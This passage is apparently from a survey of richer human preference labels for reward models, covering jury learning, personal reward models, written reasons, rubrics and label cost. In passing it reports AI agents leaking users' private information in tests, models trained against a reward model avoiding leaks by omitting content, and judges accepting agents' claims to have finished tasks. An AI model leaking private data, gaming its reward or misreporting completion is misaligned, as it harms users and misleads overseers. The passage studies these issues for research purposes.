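These results complicate the advice to include a range of agreement levels. The model trained on a range was best at judging whether a summary was well organised and covered the important points, but much worse than the high-agreement model at judging whether the summary was true to its source. A developer of a medical chatbot might therefore prefer the high-agreement model. The model trained on the random set, which had a similar mix of agreement levels to the range, did well on all four qualities.

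In practice, it may be enough to leave disputed comparisons in the data. Consistent with this, Stiennon and colleagues found that removing labels raters felt less confident about made their reward model worse. Keeping disputed comparisons also adds no cost, while measuring agreement means paying for extra votes.

### Who gave the label

A developer that stores a rater identifier with each label can train a model to predict how each rater would label an example. One design that Gooding and Mansoor describe trains a single neural network to predict each rater's labels as a separate task, so that the network learns what raters have in common and how each one differs.

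*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for classifying toxic comments that predicts how each rater in the dataset would label a comment. The person running the system specifies a jury, for example one in which most seats go to women and Black people because they are common targets of online harassment. The system fills the seats with raters who match and combines their predicted votes. The diverse juries that practitioners put together changed 14% of the classifications.

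The 14% mainly shows how much depends on the choice of jury, since a changed classification isn't necessarily a better one. In the headache example, a jury of the five raters picks A by three votes to two, but replacing rater 2 with another person like rater 4 makes it three to two for B. Majority voting leaves this choice implicit in how a vendor happened to recruit raters, while jury learning requires someone to make it openly.

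Choosing jurors by group works only if group membership helps predict their votes. Demographic traits barely predicted the harm scores that Li and colleagues collected, so a seat reserved for "a woman over 60" might go to someone whose views on harm are close to average. Jury learning partly avoids this problem because it predicts the votes of individuals, not of a typical group member.

More recent work gives each user a personal reward model. Training a separate model for everyone would need far too many labels, so Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people share a small number of basic tastes and differ in how they weigh them:

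$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, f_k(x, y)$$

Here $f_k(x, y)$ is how well response $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies taste $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about that taste. Suppose the two tastes are ease of reading and completeness. Response A scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and response B scores 0 and 2. If rater 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A gets a total of 1.6 and B gets 0.4. If rater 5 has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the totals are reversed. The model learns the tastes from everyone's labels, so a new user only has to supply enough choices to set their own weights.

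Shenfeld and colleagues report that about ten answers from a user are enough to personalise responses, and that people preferred these to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time. However, Movva and colleagues found only a slight gain from estimating people's individual tastes. Ten answers are unlikely to show what someone wants from advice about grief, even if they show that the person likes lists.

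Many datasets also have too few labels per person to learn the basic tastes well. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per rater, but *PrivacyAlign*, the dataset on what AI agents should disclose, has about six annotations per person (3,516 from 599 people).

The method also creates a privacy risk, because a long run of choices linked to one identifier can reveal a lot about a person even without a name. Someone who keeps preferring advice that avoids a doctor's bill probably has little money or no insurance. A user's profile can also reveal a lot, and an AI agent that can read the profile may pass it on. In tests with *PrivacyAlign*, GPT-5.5 leaked the least of six leading models under an ordinary prompt but still disclosed something sensitive in 23.3% of its messages. The researchers chose scenarios in which models tend to leak, so the rate in normal use is probably lower.

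Even a perfect personal reward model does not settle whose view should apply. The seventy-year-old who fell in the kitchen may like short, reassuring answers, so a model that correctly learned this preference would favour A, the dangerous answer. With Coyne's separate questions, the user could decide the tone and length while a doctor decided on the warning signs. Privacy questions are harder to divide this way, because a message that suits the sender may expose somebody else.

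### Written reasons in a judge's context

If a rater writes down why they chose one response over another, a developer can show the explanation to an AI judge or train a model on it. *PrivacyAlign* showed the written reasons only to the judge, so it does not compare these two options, though it is sometimes read that way.

Raters read a scenario in which an AI agent has to send a message for its user, along with two possible messages. They marked any leaks and omissions, chose the better message and explained why. They then saw an AI-generated list of which facts appeared in which message and could revise their answers. Showing the list only afterwards is sensible because it lets raters correct oversights without influencing their first impression.

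The researchers used these annotations in two ways to train small language models:

- An AI judge compared new messages while looking at the raters' full annotations for the same scenario, including their reasons. The researchers told it to treat these as guidance, since raters may miss things or disagree.
- A reward model learned from the raters' preferences and leak labels across all the training scenarios. It then compared new messages without seeing any annotations.

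They also trained models with an existing method, CI-RL, which rewards a message for containing certain strings and avoiding others. The table gives the share of the finished models' messages that neither leaked anything sensitive nor left out anything important.

| Language model | Before training | CI-RL | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
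| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge with annotations did better in every comparison, but we can't tell how much the written reasons contributed. The judge also had information about omissions, which the researchers left out of the reward model's training because raters had marked too few. Models trained with the reward model learned to avoid leaks by saying less. On the Nemotron model, both methods cut leaks to about 28%, but the reward model raised omissions from 53% to 62%, while the judge lowered them slightly to 51%. The omission labels alone might account for much of the judge's advantage. A fairer test would give the judge the same labels with and without the written reasons.

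The annotations as a whole made AI judges more consistent. On new messages, the average agreement between pairs of judges about leaks rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71. To check accuracy, the researchers also carefully labelled 30 test scenarios themselves. When judges saw the annotations for one message and assessed the other, their agreement with the researchers on leaks rose from 0.45 to 0.54. The majority vote of the raters' own labels agreed more closely with the researchers, at 0.62.

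This method is expensive to extend because the judge needs human annotations for every training scenario. A developer who wants to add 10,000 scenarios has to pay people to annotate them, and *PrivacyAlign* paid its raters £10 an hour. A trained reward model can score new scenarios without further human work.

NVIDIA used written reasons differently in its HelpSteer3 project (2025). Raters wrote comments on what was good or bad about a response, and others revised responses based on such comments. NVIDIA trained one model to write feedback and another to edit responses using it, so the comments improve an answer directly instead of becoming part of a score. For the headache question, the feedback model might write that A has no warning signs, and the editing model could add two or three without making A as long as B, a change raters can't request by choosing between A and B.

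### Reasons for settling disputes

Written reasons can also help people correct labels before training. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a computer task, such as editing a file or finding a price. Three people read the full record of each attempt, marked it as a success or a failure, and explained their decision in writing. The researchers say that writing explanations discourages snap judgements and gives reviewers something concrete to examine when raters disagree.

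The raters were unanimous on 75% of 1,128 attempts. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and decided each verdict by discussion, not by counting votes. They discarded 109 attempts with quality problems, leaving 1,019. A further review of the hardest cases covered 373 attempts and found that 18 still had the wrong label. The whole process, including that review, took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per remaining attempt.

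Senior review suits this task because there is usually a fact to establish, such as whether the agent saved the file. With the headache answers, reviewers would be settling priorities as well as medical facts, but they could at least see from written reasons that rater 3 was thinking about the cost of a doctor and hadn't just overlooked something.

Sun and colleagues also used the disagreements to build a separate test of 284 difficult attempts, most of which had divided the raters. The best AI judge was right on 89.7% of the full set but only 69.7% of the difficult one, where always answering "failure" would do equally well. Many judges accepted an agent's claim that it had finished. The researchers would have found it harder to assemble this test if they had stored only the final verdicts.

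Sun and colleagues trained their reward models on assessments by AI judges and did not use the human raters' reasons. The AI judges assessed a separate and much larger set of attempts, and only those on which strong judges nearly all agreed were kept. The reward models learned to imitate the judges' reasoning as well as their verdicts. On the difficult test, the smaller model was right 60.2% of the time, up from 39.4% before training. This is a large gain for a small model, but it shows the value of written reasoning from AI judges, not from human raters.

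### Criteria and rubrics

The reasons so far explain a verdict after a rater has reached it. A rubric sets out the criteria beforehand. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues give each prompt its own rubric. A simple way to turn an AI judge's findings into a reward is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The table applies two sets of weights to the headache answers.

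| Criterion | A | B | Cautious weights | Practical weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Mentions seeing a doctor | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Someone in pain can take it in at a glance | Yes | No | 1 | 4 |
| **Score for A** | | | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| **Score for B** | | | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The judge's findings are the same in both cases, and only the weights decide which answer wins. A conventional reward model makes a similar trade-off between readability and safety, but nobody can look it up. With a rubric, a doctor could read the weights and object to them, which is the method's main advantage over preference labels.

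But a rubric also standardises the judgement again, replacing the five raters' different meanings of "better" with one list written by one person or language model. Rater 3's concern about the cost of a visit isn't on the list, so it has no effect, whereas in a vote it at least contributed to the result. The trained model can also sacrifice anything missing from the list, as Mahmoud and colleagues found.

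A developer can reduce these problems by asking raters with different priorities to write the criteria and asking people who haven't seen the rubric to check the finished model. The raters' notes on each request in the DeepResearch project would be a natural source of criteria.

Llama 2 is an early and much simpler example of using separate criteria. Meta collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each, because it thought the tension between the two goals might make it hard for a single model to learn both. An explicit rule then combined the scores. The safety score became the reward if the prompt seemed likely to produce an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score became the reward. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below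 it. A developer who wanted more caution could raise the threshold without collecting new labels.

Another option is to store a criterion with each comparison. Jin and colleagues did this in Omni-Reward, which covers text, images, video and audio. Each record contains a criterion, a prompt, two responses and the preferred response under that criterion. The headache pair could appear twice without conflict, with A preferred for "easy to take in" and B for "covers the warning signs". Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, but the reward model also takes the criterion as input when scoring each response.

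People wrote the criteria in the test set, but GPT-4o wrote those for the 69,000 training pairs. For each pair, it invented a preference that would favour one of the responses, and three other models checked that the label matched. The reward model can learn from these pairs how to follow a stated criterion, but not which criteria raters actually apply. When ties were allowed, it chose correctly 65.4% of the time on the test set, just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.5%. Jin and colleagues found that training on stated criteria was crucial for adapting to different preferences.

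### What each method has to beat

A richer label should be more useful than a bare choice, but developers need to know whether it is more useful than the extra choices they could collect for the same money.

| Family | Method | What it adds to the record | Main result | Tested against an equal budget of ordinary labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied loss | How much better the response is | 92.7% accuracy, up from 91.5% | Nearly: the grade takes little extra time |
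| Division | Padmakumar and colleagues | Ten machine judgements per pair | Correlation of 0.63 on open-ended prompts, up from 0.57 | Yes for human labels, but the machine judgements are extra |
| Division | Gooding and Mansoor | Several people's votes per comparison | A spread of agreement gave the most accurate model | Equal comparisons, but not shown to be equal votes |
| Identity | *Jury Learning* | Who gave each label | Diverse juries changed 14% of classifications | No |
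| Identity | Personal reward models | About ten answers per user | Preferred to GPT-4o's ordinary responses 67% of the time | No |
| Reasons | *PrivacyAlign* | Leaks, omissions and written reasons | 32.6% clean messages, against 26.1% with a trained reward model | No: both methods used the same annotation project |
| Reasons | *OSReward* | Written reasons and senior review | Settled disputes over a quarter of the attempts | No |
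| Criteria | *Rubrics as Rewards* | Weighted criteria for each prompt | Makes the standard visible | No |
| Criteria | Omni-Reward | A criterion for each comparison | 65.4% accuracy on human-written criteria | No |

(The *PrivacyAlign* figures are for the Nemotron model.)

Methods that take annotators little extra time come closest to an equal-budget test, and their gains are small. Clicking on a grade takes almost no time, so comparing reward models trained with and without grades on the same pairs is reasonably fair. The same comparison would overstate the benefit of written reasons, because annotators could use the time spent writing them to label more pairs.

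Raters can make more choices in the same time if they don't also have to explain them, but how many more depends on the task. At the speeds measured in *PERSONAJUDGE*, 100 hours of work would produce about 6,270 choices without reasons or 1,080 with spoken reasons. If the responses are long and raters only have to mark the passages they dislike, the same 100 hours would produce about 860 choices without marked passages or 790 with them. Spoken reasons would therefore have to be very informative to make up for the lost choices, but marked passages would not.

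The result would also depend on how the reward model is tested. If the test data contains only majority votes, a model's score doesn't improve when it correctly predicts that 40% of people prefer B or that rater 3 worries about money. Its score could even fall when it correctly predicts the choice of someone who disagreed with the majority. Padmakumar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing against the estimated share of people who would prefer each response. Testing personal reward models would require new choices from the same individuals, and testing the use of medical reasons would require doctors to check whether the advice had improved.
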